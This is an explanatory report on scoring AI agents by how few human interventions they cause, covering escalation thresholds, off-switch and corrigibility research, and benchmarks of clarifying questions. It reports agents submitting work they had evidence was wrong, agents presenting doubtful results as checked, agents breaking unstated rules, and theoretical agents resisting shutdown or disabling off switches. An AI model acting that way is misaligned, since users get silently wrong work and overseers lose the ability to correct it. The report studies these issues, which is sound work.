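# Optimizing AI agents to minimize human interventions

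## How an agent decides when interventions are what it is scored on

An AI agent working on someone's behalf must repeatedly choose between acting on its best guess and bringing in a person. We can use decision theory to make this choice if we know how likely the guess is to be right and what penalty each outcome carries. If the penalties change, the best choice can change too, even when the agent's knowledge stays the same. A developer who scores an agent only on its number of human interventions (the points at which a person must answer, correct, approve or take over) has changed the penalties, and we can use simple algebra to work out how far this shifts the decision.

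### The threshold that minimizes real costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple version of the problem. An agent makes a prediction on a yes-or-no question and has probability p of being right. If it escalates, meaning that it passes the decision to a person, that person spends some labor, at a cost c_l. If it acts and turns out to be wrong, the person bears an error cost c_w, which is larger than c_l. Acting correctly costs nothing. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, while escalating costs c_l whatever p may be, and escalating is cheaper when

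c_l < (1 − p)c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, the confidence below which the agent should hand over the decision. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the cost of an error is four times the cost of a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If the ratio is ten, the threshold is 90%, and if it is a hundred, the threshold is 99%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost if the agent is calibrated, meaning that decisions it rates at 80%, for example, are right 80% of the time.

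The rule is decades older than language models. Designers of classifiers that can decline to answer call it Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that a classifier should decline when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining and the penalty for an error is 1.

A second theorem covers agents whose confidence is off by a constant amount, μ. Such an agent compares p + μ with the threshold, so it behaves as if the threshold were lower by μ. With c_l = 1 and c_w = 10, the right threshold is 0.9. An agent that overrates itself by 0.1 will act on a decision whose true p is 0.85, at an expected cost of 1.5, when asking would have cost 1. An agent that underrates itself by 0.05 will ask about a decision whose true p is 0.93, at a cost of 1, when acting would have had an expected cost of 0.7. The proof shows that the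 average cost over all tasks falls as the threshold rises to the right value, then increases as it rises further. A larger bias in either direction therefore raises the cost, as long as some tasks have a p between the right threshold and the shifted one.

How fast the loss grows with overconfidence depends on the tasks. Each misjudged task adds a loss proportional to its distance from the right threshold, so if tasks are spread evenly over all confidence levels, the total loss grows with the square of the bias. With the numbers above, overconfidence of 0.1 adds an average loss of 0.05 per task, and overconfidence of 0.3 adds 0.45. Earlier work on classifiers found the same problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites results by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant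 errors.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat costs as known and fixed, though they concede that real costs may be uncertain or vary with the context. They also assume, in effect, that the person always answers correctly. If the person errs with probability q, an escalation costs c_l + q·c_w and the threshold falls to 1 − q − c_l/c_w. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which eight participants reviewed the work of AI agents. They missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, though in two of those five it was debatable what counted as an error. A q of one in eight would lower the threshold in the example from 0.9 to 0.775. Human error is therefore a reason to ask less often, but that reason is unrelated to the number of interventions.

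### The same decision under a count

Now suppose the developer scores the agent only on how few interventions it causes. The derivation below is this report's own.

Asking costs one intervention for certain. A wrong guess costs k interventions if somebody notices it, which happens with probability d, and otherwise it costs none. Guessing therefore leads to (1 − p)dk interventions on average. The agent asks only when

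(1 − p)dk > 1, which rearranges to p < 1 − 1/(dk).

If dk is 1 or less, this threshold is zero or negative, so the agent never asks, even when it has no chance of making the right decision.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure, with c_l = 1 and c_w = 10 still. People notice half of its mistakes (d = 0.5) and need two interventions to fix each one they notice (k = 2). The expected real cost is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for guessing and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. But if it is scored on interventions, it guesses, because guessing leads to an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3 interventions and asking leads to 1. Because dk = 1 here, it would guess however unsure it was.

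The effect is starker across a whole workload. Suppose the agent's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across its tasks. If it never asks, it causes 0.5 interventions and real costs of 5 per task. If it asks whenever its confidence is below the right threshold of 0.9, it causes about 0.9 interventions and real costs of 0.95 per task. A manager who saw only the interventions would prefer the agent that never asks, because it needs people about 45% less often, even though its real costs are more than five times as high.

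Comparing the two formulas shows when a count does no harm. The thresholds 1 − 1/(dk) and 1 − c_l/c_w coincide only when dk = c_w/c_l. The left side is the number of interventions that an average mistake produces. The right side is the number of interventions that a mistake is worth. When an error costs ten times as much as a question, so that the right threshold is 0.90, the count leads to these thresholds instead:

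| Share of mistakes noticed (d) | Interventions per noticed mistake (k) | dk | The agent asks when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | never asks |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.95 |

The last row shows that scoring an agent on its intervention count can also make it ask too many questions, if people intervene over mistakes more than the mistakes deserve. But this happens only when the product is large, and d can never exceed 1.

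The condition comes closest to holding where people inspect everything the agent produces and the only harm from an error is the work of fixing it. Examples are a slide deck whose owner will read every page before the meeting, and code in a project with thorough tests, as long as a failed test brings a person back. The condition fails badly for the mistakes that Zhou and colleagues list as going beyond lost time, such as an email to the wrong recipient, a permanently deleted file or a breach of privacy. Someone may notice the deleted file within a minute, but they have only one complaint to make, and further interventions can't restore the file. In such work k is small exactly where c_w is large.

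Minimizing interventions can lead a developer to choose a slower arrangement, even when time is the only concern. Zhou and colleagues built a scheduler that decides when an agent should pause for a person to check its progress, and they designed it to minimize the time a task takes, not the number of pauses. They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with scheduled checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks and 265 with the single check, a reduction of 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. The extra confirmations took time, but people spent 17% less time finding errors and the agents spent 22% less redoing steps. The scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task, but made the task slightly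 slower when it came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, somewhat more than the agents' assumed accuracy per step would produce, so the average saving in ordinary use may well be smaller.

The expression (1 − p)dk also shows that the count can fall for different reasons, which can't be distinguished from the count alone. It falls when p rises, which is the intended result. It also falls when k falls, perhaps because the agent's mistakes have become easier to repair or because people have given up repairing them. Finally, it falls when d falls, because fewer people notice the mistakes. An agent can influence d through its own reports. If it describes a doubtful result as finished and checked, people are less likely to complain, even though the result is no better.

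A developer could restore the right threshold by raising the agent's penalty for each noticed mistake to c_w/(d·c_l), which is equivalent to 20 interventions in the example. But the developer must know d to set this penalty, and unnoticed mistakes can't be counted unless someone looks for them.

This analysis describes an agent that exactly optimizes a bare count of interventions, and few developers use a bare count. Robotics researchers do penalize interventions in training, but they also reward the task. *Res-HIL* (2026), for instance, limits the penalty so that it cannot overwhelm the reward for task success. An agent's reluctance to ask also doesn't show that it was rewarded for not asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models differ widely in the thresholds they apply, even in tests that gave them no information about costs. The algebra gives a reason to expect trouble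 when agents are scored on a count, but experiments are needed to tell whether that is why a particular agent doesn't ask.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same difficulty in people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of whatever the tests covered. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

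In the simplest form of the model, the worker divides effort between task 1, whose results the employer can measure with some noise, and task 2, whose results the employer cannot measure at all. Pay rises with measured results at a rate α₁. The best rate for the employer and worker together is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly effort on each becomes burdensome, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one task gets when the worker puts more into the other. The denominator makes the rate smaller when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ₁²), as in ordinary models of incentive pay. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, and in the numerator the employer must subtract the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces. If that loss is large enough,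 the best rate is zero or even negative, however well the employer can measure task 1. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the extreme case of competing tasks with a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some care. The contractor finds an hour spent on either equally burdensome, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to spend all his time on finishing punctually and none on care. Under a fixed wage, he will divide his time as the homeowner asks, because he doesn't mind working up to a point. The best contract therefore contains no incentive pay, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The proof depends on his willingness to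 do some work without extra pay, since otherwise he would do no work for a fixed wage.

For an AI agent, the measured task is keeping the intervention count low, and the unmeasured task is being correct where nobody looks. The weight given to the count in training, or in customers' choice of product, corresponds to α₁. The analogy is loose in places, since a model earns no wage and does not get tired. But the conflict is sharper than the contractor's in one respect. The contractor's care and punctuality only compete for hours, whereas an agent that lowers its count by not asking a question in a doubtful case skips the check by the same act.

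General competence has the opposite effect. An agent that plans better or reads its instructions more closely needs less help and also makes fewer mistakes that nobody sees. C₁₂ is then negative, and the optimal reward under the formula is stronger. The multitask result is therefore not a general argument against rewarding autonomy. Whether to reward it depends on how an agent under pressure actually reduces its intervention count, which cannot be determined from the model.

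Holmstrom and Milgrom point to remedies. Factories that pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely, which turns an unmeasured task into a measured one. An employer can also separate the jobs, giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer might copy this by applying an intervention target only to work that people check in full. The evidence behind the theory comes from human organizations. In the electronics industry, for example, researchers found that difficulty measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent representatives.

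### Interventions as information

When an agent is scored on the number of interventions, a person's answer counts only as a penalty. An older way of designing agents also values the information in the answer. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability p that the user would want to schedule something in response. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

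Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not, and the program chooses the option with the highest expected utility, given the probability p that the user wants it. Suppose, for illustration, that acting is worth 1 when the user wants the service and 0 when not, that doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 1, and that asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7. The expected utility is then p for acting, 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing, and 0.7 + 0.1p for asking. The program should do nothing when p is below about 0.33, act when it is above about 0.78, and ask when it is in between. Horvitz allowed for the annoyance of a needless question and noted that the utilities change with the user's situation. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in other work, so the program should require a higher probability before acting. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the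 two thresholds themselves.

Subtracting an intervention penalty of 0.2 from the value of every question in the example eliminates the middle band, where the program asks. As its confidence rises, the program now switches directly from doing nothing to acting, at a probability of about 0.56. This is the correct outcome if 0.2 matches the actual burden of a question on the user. If the penalty comes from someone's performance target, the user loses questions that were worth answering.

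*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to the most drastic intervention, switching a machine off. A robot has a plan but is uncertain of the plan's value, U, to a human. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

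*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell that shows why an agent can do better by asking before it acts. A digital assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice will approve in 60% of cases, with an average value of 30, and refuse in the rest, so asking is worth 18 on average. Asking is worth 8 more because her refusals prevent a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

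Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result for a rational human. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is the expected benefit of the cases where the plan is good or the expected harm of the cases where it is bad, whichever is smaller. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. By the robot's own estimate, a refusal does it no harm, because the refusal is evidence that the plan was bad.

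But the game does not penalize waiting, and the gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the assistant now believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. With a penalty of 1 per question, the assistant would still ask in the first case but would book without asking in this one. This penalty is the c_l of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, and it is reasonable as long as it measures the trouble a question causes Alice. Scoring the agent only on the number of interventions keeps the penalty but leaves out the harm of a bad booking unless Alice complains.

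The result also depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody should give the toddler an off switch. When their model allows for human mistakes, the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about the plan and shrinks with the human's tendency to overrule good plans. They warn designers that a robot too sure of its own judgment will be hard to correct, and one too unsure will be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human irrationality.

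Neth shows that in the second hotel case, the assistant does better by booking without asking if there is just over a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents her wishes. A garbled microphone or a moment of self-deception could cause such an error. The assistant still values information in this case, but if it defers, it can't disregard an answer it has reason to doubt. Much then depends on its initial beliefs, which Neth points out may be as hard to specify correctly as the preferences it was supposed to learn.

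*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the effects of programmer mistakes. In one game, the agent has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. An agent with the error treats a shutdown command as uninformative and ignores it, causing losses so large that the human loses on average by playing. A built-in rule to obey the command makes the game worth playing again, unless the agent can avoid situations in which the human could press the shutdown button. Carey concludes that an agent's uncertainty about human preferences cannot replace a working off switch.

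The main objection to the whole approach is called fully updated deference. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can, and that an agent that foresees this may resist shutdown now so it can act on its conclusions later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already seen part of the problem, observing that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself.

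*Updated deference is not a strong argument* argues that the objection deserves less weight. A commenter replied that the objection establishes something narrower, which is that uncertainty does not keep an agent correctable after all the evidence is in. Its designers therefore still need a learning procedure that ends up with the right values, a problem some researchers had hoped correctability would let them avoid.

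In everyday work, it is often good for an agent to stop deferring to its user. An assistant that has learned Alice's taste in hotels should stop asking her about them, and its intervention count will fall as a result. But the count will also fall if the assistant has learned her taste wrongly and she puts up with the rooms. To tell these cases apart, someone has to review the bookings the assistant made without asking.

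In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi builds deference directly into the agent's goals instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi proves that no single reward signal can make an agent meet all of a standard set of five criteria for accepting correction, across a class of problems in which the agent can be shut down or can tamper with its own reward. Nayebi therefore splits the agent's goals into five ranked parts, with deference to people at the top and a bounded task reward at the bottom. The parts are weighted so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one. If the task reward included a penalty for interventions, no reduction in the number of questions the agent asked could make up for a loss of deference.

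## Asking fewer clarifying questions

The simplest way for an agent to cause fewer interventions is to skip clarifying questions, in which it asks for missing information and then continues the task itself. Skipped questions are harder to notice than a crash or refusal, which brings a person back at once, because the agent still delivers its work on time and the work looks finished.

Suppose a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing records, but neither the request nor the database defines "quick". The agent can choose a plausible cutoff, write a query that runs without errors and report a total. The user can't tell from the total that the agent invented the cutoff, and anything the agent later builds on that number will rely on the same guess.

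The example comes from HiL-Bench, a test of whether agents ask for help at the right times, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) also describes bolder guesses. In one task, according to the background notes, the production database had no "economic_resilience" column. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the user's phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and ran its query. In another task, the user wanted mentorship badges, but the model dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

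### Why ordinary benchmarks reward guessing

Most tests of coding agents can't show whether an agent guesses missing information or asks for it. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a real bug report and checks whether its patch passes the project's tests. If the report left out a value, an agent that guessed it correctly and an agent that asked for it would get the same score. Benchmark designers usually supply everything the agent needs, so an agent that would never ask scores as well as one that knows when to ask.

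*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) makes a parallel argument about factual questions. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing gives the better expected score however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with invented facts.

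They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A guess then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. This is Chow's rule in another form. Ordinary scoring sets t to zero, as a bare intervention count can.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds an experiment in which four leading models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared their two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would have a reason not to use the method. On the same test, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher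 on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, makes far fewer errors.

The argument applies only partly to agents, because a clarifying question can lead to an answer that lets the agent finish, whereas "I don't know" ends the attempt. If somebody is there to reply, pass-or-fail scoring favors asking. It discourages questions only on tests where nobody replies, which until recently included nearly all tests of coding agents. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use such scores throughout development to choose data, algorithms and models. Their experiment changed the prompts and scoring without retraining any model, so it supports the claim about incentives but doesn't measure how far those incentives have shaped today's models.

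### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench removes information that an agent needs and provides someone who can supply it. Trinh and colleagues took 150 software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents change real codebases, and 150 database tasks from BIRD, in which agents write SQL queries to answer plain-English questions. They chose tasks that the best models could usually solve with full information. Trained annotators then added three to five blockers to each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent cannot resolve without asking someone.

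About 42% of the blockers are missing information, such as an undefined cutoff for a "quick" pit stop. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for results from "countries in the Middle East", a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a question concerns schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Each blocker had to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, and have one exact resolution that the agent could not find or guess. For instance, annotators could not hide the number of times a program should retry a failed connection, because an experienced developer would guess three. Resolving one blocker could not reveal the answer to another. Human reviewers checked every task against these rules in five or six rounds.

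Many of the gaps appear only once the agent has started working. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask about them, but no access to the databases. It identified 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. Asking a batch of questions at the start therefore works poorly, because the agent has to notice many of the gaps during the work, often after it has formed a view of what the user wants.

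The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the recorded answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Measured against human judgments of the same questions, the model's matches were correct 97% of the time, and it caught 91% of the questions that deserved an answer. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should use the tool whenever it can't resolve something from its surroundings.

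Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if it passed two checks. Reference models had to fail it at least 95% of the time without ask_human, which shows that they could rarely get around the blockers. At least one model also had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given every answer in advance, which shows that the blockers were the main obstacle.

### What the agents did

The table gives results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeds. "Blockers resolved" is the share of blockers the agent asked about successfully, and "useful questions" is the share of its questions that targeted a blocker. Trinh and colleagues combine these two shares into one score, Ask-F1.

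| Model | Solved with full information | Solved with ask_human | Blockers resolved | Useful questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
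| **Software engineering tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |

Every model lost at least 50 percentage points when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, although the average task had four blockers. More than half of its questions were useful, so its main fault was asking too few. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four times as often on the database tasks and solved about seven times as many of them, but a customer who compared the two agents by intervention counts would prefer GPT-5.3-Codex.

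Claude Opus 4.6 had a different problem on the software tasks, where most of its questions were not about the blockers. As a result, it resolved only about a third of the blockers, even though it asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average number of blockers. An agent that often interrupts its user may still guess at important details.

These falls are steep partly because HiL-Bench requires an agent to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so a moderate rate of missed questions leads to a high rate of failure. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It will then succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

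HiL-Bench's rules for choosing blockers also limit how far its results apply to everyday work. The benchmark includes only gaps that an agent can't sensibly fill by guessing, whereas many gaps in ordinary requests have an obvious answer. Its scores measure how often agents failed to ask when they needed to, but not how often ordinary users give them tasks that require asking.

### Agents that don't notice, and agents that notice and continue

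Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and checked samples of the classifications by hand. The two GPT models failed mostly because they did not notice that information was missing. On the database tasks without ask_human, false beliefs accounted for 89% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning failures and 76% of GPT-5.4's. Adding ask_human changed these patterns little, since an agent that does not notice missing information has no reason to ask for it.

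Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more of the gaps in the database tasks but often asked about them too broadly to get an answer. Without ask_human, 56% of its failures in using tools came from never taking the decisive step, such as running the query. With ask_human, that share fell to 18%, while the share in which it acted but got the details wrong rose from 38% to 82%. Being able to ask seems to have encouraged the agent to act before it had learned enough to act correctly, though the figures with ask_human cover only 17 failures.

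Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. According to Scale AI's summary of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026), this happened in 45% of the model's "alignment failures", cases where an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Opus 4.6 was also the only model to state in its reasoning that a task was impossible.

The 45% for Claude represents nine of 20 failures, all from attempts in which the agent had no way to ask. With ask_human available, Claude submitted answers despite clear evidence that they were wrong in eight of 20 failures, GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 of 34, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 35. These samples are too small to establish that Claude was more prone to this behavior than the others, but they show that agents from several developers submitted work when they had evidence that it was wrong and could have asked for help.

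None of the models reported any of the software tasks as impossible. They submitted patches that had failed tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex often resubmitted the same work immediately after being prompted to reconsider it. Noticing a gap and acting on it therefore seem to be separate abilities, and an agent needs both to ask a useful question.

### Newer models ask better

Models released since then do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%, while GPT-5.3 Codex was last with 4.3%. Newer models have not always scored higher, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below the earlier GPT-5.5 with 39.7%.

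Scores on the leaderboard and in the paper are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper's combined results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35.3% and 20%, while GPT-5.4's score is nearly the same in both. Scale Labs doesn't explain the changes. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the improvement may come from developers training their models on these tasks or similar ones. But these factors don't easily explain the large gap between the oldest and newest models on the leaderboard, and the original finding that no leading model could solve half of the tasks no longer holds.

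Coding ability alone is unlikely to explain the remaining failures. Scale Labs reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro, where agents have the information they need. On HiL-Bench, where some of that information is missing, it scored 57.0%. The two tests use different tasks and different software to run the agent, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much missing information lowers the score.

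A test with more realistic jobs supports the same conclusion. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. An agent could question a simulated client without limit, but then had to build the software without further help. The table shows how often two smaller models delivered software that passed every test.

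| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62% of the lost performance for the first model and 52% for the second. The agents' instructions required them to clarify important details, so these results don't show how often they would ask on their own. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the jobs, the most of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested.

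Some of the remaining failures were unrelated to questions the agents hadn't asked. Li and colleagues gave each agent a separate quiz on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, agents got 2.8–6.4% of the requirements the client had fully explained wrong. They also failed to implement some requirements they had described correctly.

### Gaps that don't stop the work

HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar mostly concern information an agent needs to produce the right result. An agent can also lack information about what it is allowed to do, and it can often finish the job without noticing the gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions where the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160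 runs.

When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks, compared with 77.0% when they had full information. When the constraints were missing, they completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one rule that the user had not stated. An agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen, so carelessness does not explain these violations. They can happen when nothing blocks an agent and it does not routinely check what it is allowed to do. Ambiguous constraints gave the agent at least some warning, but still reduced full success from 76.5% to 33.7%.

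Huang and colleagues' estimates of the benefit of asking imply that agents asked questions in roughly a third of the runs with a missing goal, but in only about one in 20 of the runs with a missing constraint. A customer who counted interventions would see few questions and a normal completion rate in the second group, although none of those runs did what the user would have wanted.

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked questions. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The comparison can't show which feature of NullClaw made the difference, but it shows that a model's tendency to ask can still change after training. Nobody replied to the agents' questions in these tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking from runs of the same task with full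 information.

### Why agents ask too little

HiL-Bench does not test why models ask too few questions. Trinh and colleagues attribute each model family's pattern to its training, but they varied only the information agents had and whether agents could ask for more. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without pressure to reduce interventions to learn whether that pressure is responsible. Trinh and colleagues did train a small model to ask better questions by rewarding it for them, which shows that rewards can change the behavior but does not show what caused it.

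Developers publish sample instructions for people who build products with their models, and some of these discourage questions, which may be one influence on how often agents ask them. OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, suggests telling the model to "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them". The same sample continues, "Do not second guess yourself", and another begins, "Bias towards action". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has similar wording for requests that are already clear enough to attempt: "Prefer making progress over stopping for clarification".

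Each guide also names exceptions. GPT-6.2 should stop to clarify if it is blocked, if the scope of the task changes significantly, if the user has to make a decision, or before it does anything destructive or irreversible. GPT-5.5 should ask when the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model which important ambiguities it should ask about.

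Asking fewer clarifying questions is sound advice for many tasks. An error does less harm when the action is easy to reverse, so the agent can act with less confidence. If the agent states its assumption, the user is also more likely to notice a wrong guess (the probability d in the earlier analysis of intervention counts). A user who reads "I counted stops under 25 seconds as quick" can correct the cutoff in one message.

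But the exceptions protect the user only if the agent notices when one applies, and the GPT models in the HiL-Bench study usually failed before noticing. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody reverses it. The agent can rerun its database query in seconds, but that won't correct a report in which the user has already put the wrong total.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may have had a similar instruction. In the blog post *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco, a user, reports finding text about this in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. According to the text, the user was not watching, and the agent should proceed without asking if an action was reversible and followed from the original request. Milco found the text in some configurations but not others. This is one user's account, not a statement from Anthropic,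 and we can't tell from it how many customers' agents received the instruction.

Such instructions can't explain the HiL-Bench results directly, because those agents were told to ask. They could still matter in everyday use, where they would add to any tendency a model already has not to ask. No published comparison measures how much a sentence like OpenAI's changes the number of necessary questions an agent fails to ask. A researcher could measure this fairly cheaply by running HiL-Bench on the same model with and without the sentence.

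### The cost of needless questions

Developers have good reasons to discourage some questions. OpenAI offers its advice partly because GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. If the user left the agent to work overnight and would have said yes, the question delays the work by several hours and provides no information.

Agents ask many questions of little value. On the HiL-Bench database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about four irrelevant questions per task, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked three to four on the software tasks. A person would have had to read every question, but these figures probably overstate the waste because the ask_human tool rejects a question that is too broad and answers only one part of a question that covers several blockers. A human colleague might answer all of it or ask what the agent meant.

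*Asking What Matters* (2026) examines software tasks in which an agent could question a simulated user before starting. It concludes that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the outcome, because the agent also has to work with irrelevant or unusable material, which offsets the benefit of any additional information.

One practical way to spot a needless question is to check whether the answer would change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that applies this test to code. The agent writes a program for each plausible answer, runs the programs and compares their behavior. If they behave differently, the question is worth asking. In tests with four coding agents and a limit of five questions, the method balanced necessary and unnecessary questions better than three other methods. It works best where the agent can produce and run the different versions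 with little time and computation, which is easier for a short program than for a month-long project.

Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's Claude blog, that reviewing every command keeps a person involved but becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or many run at once. The post is about permission to run commands, whereas an agent asks a clarifying question to get information it lacks. But permission requests and questions take up the same person's attention, and someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next question carefully.

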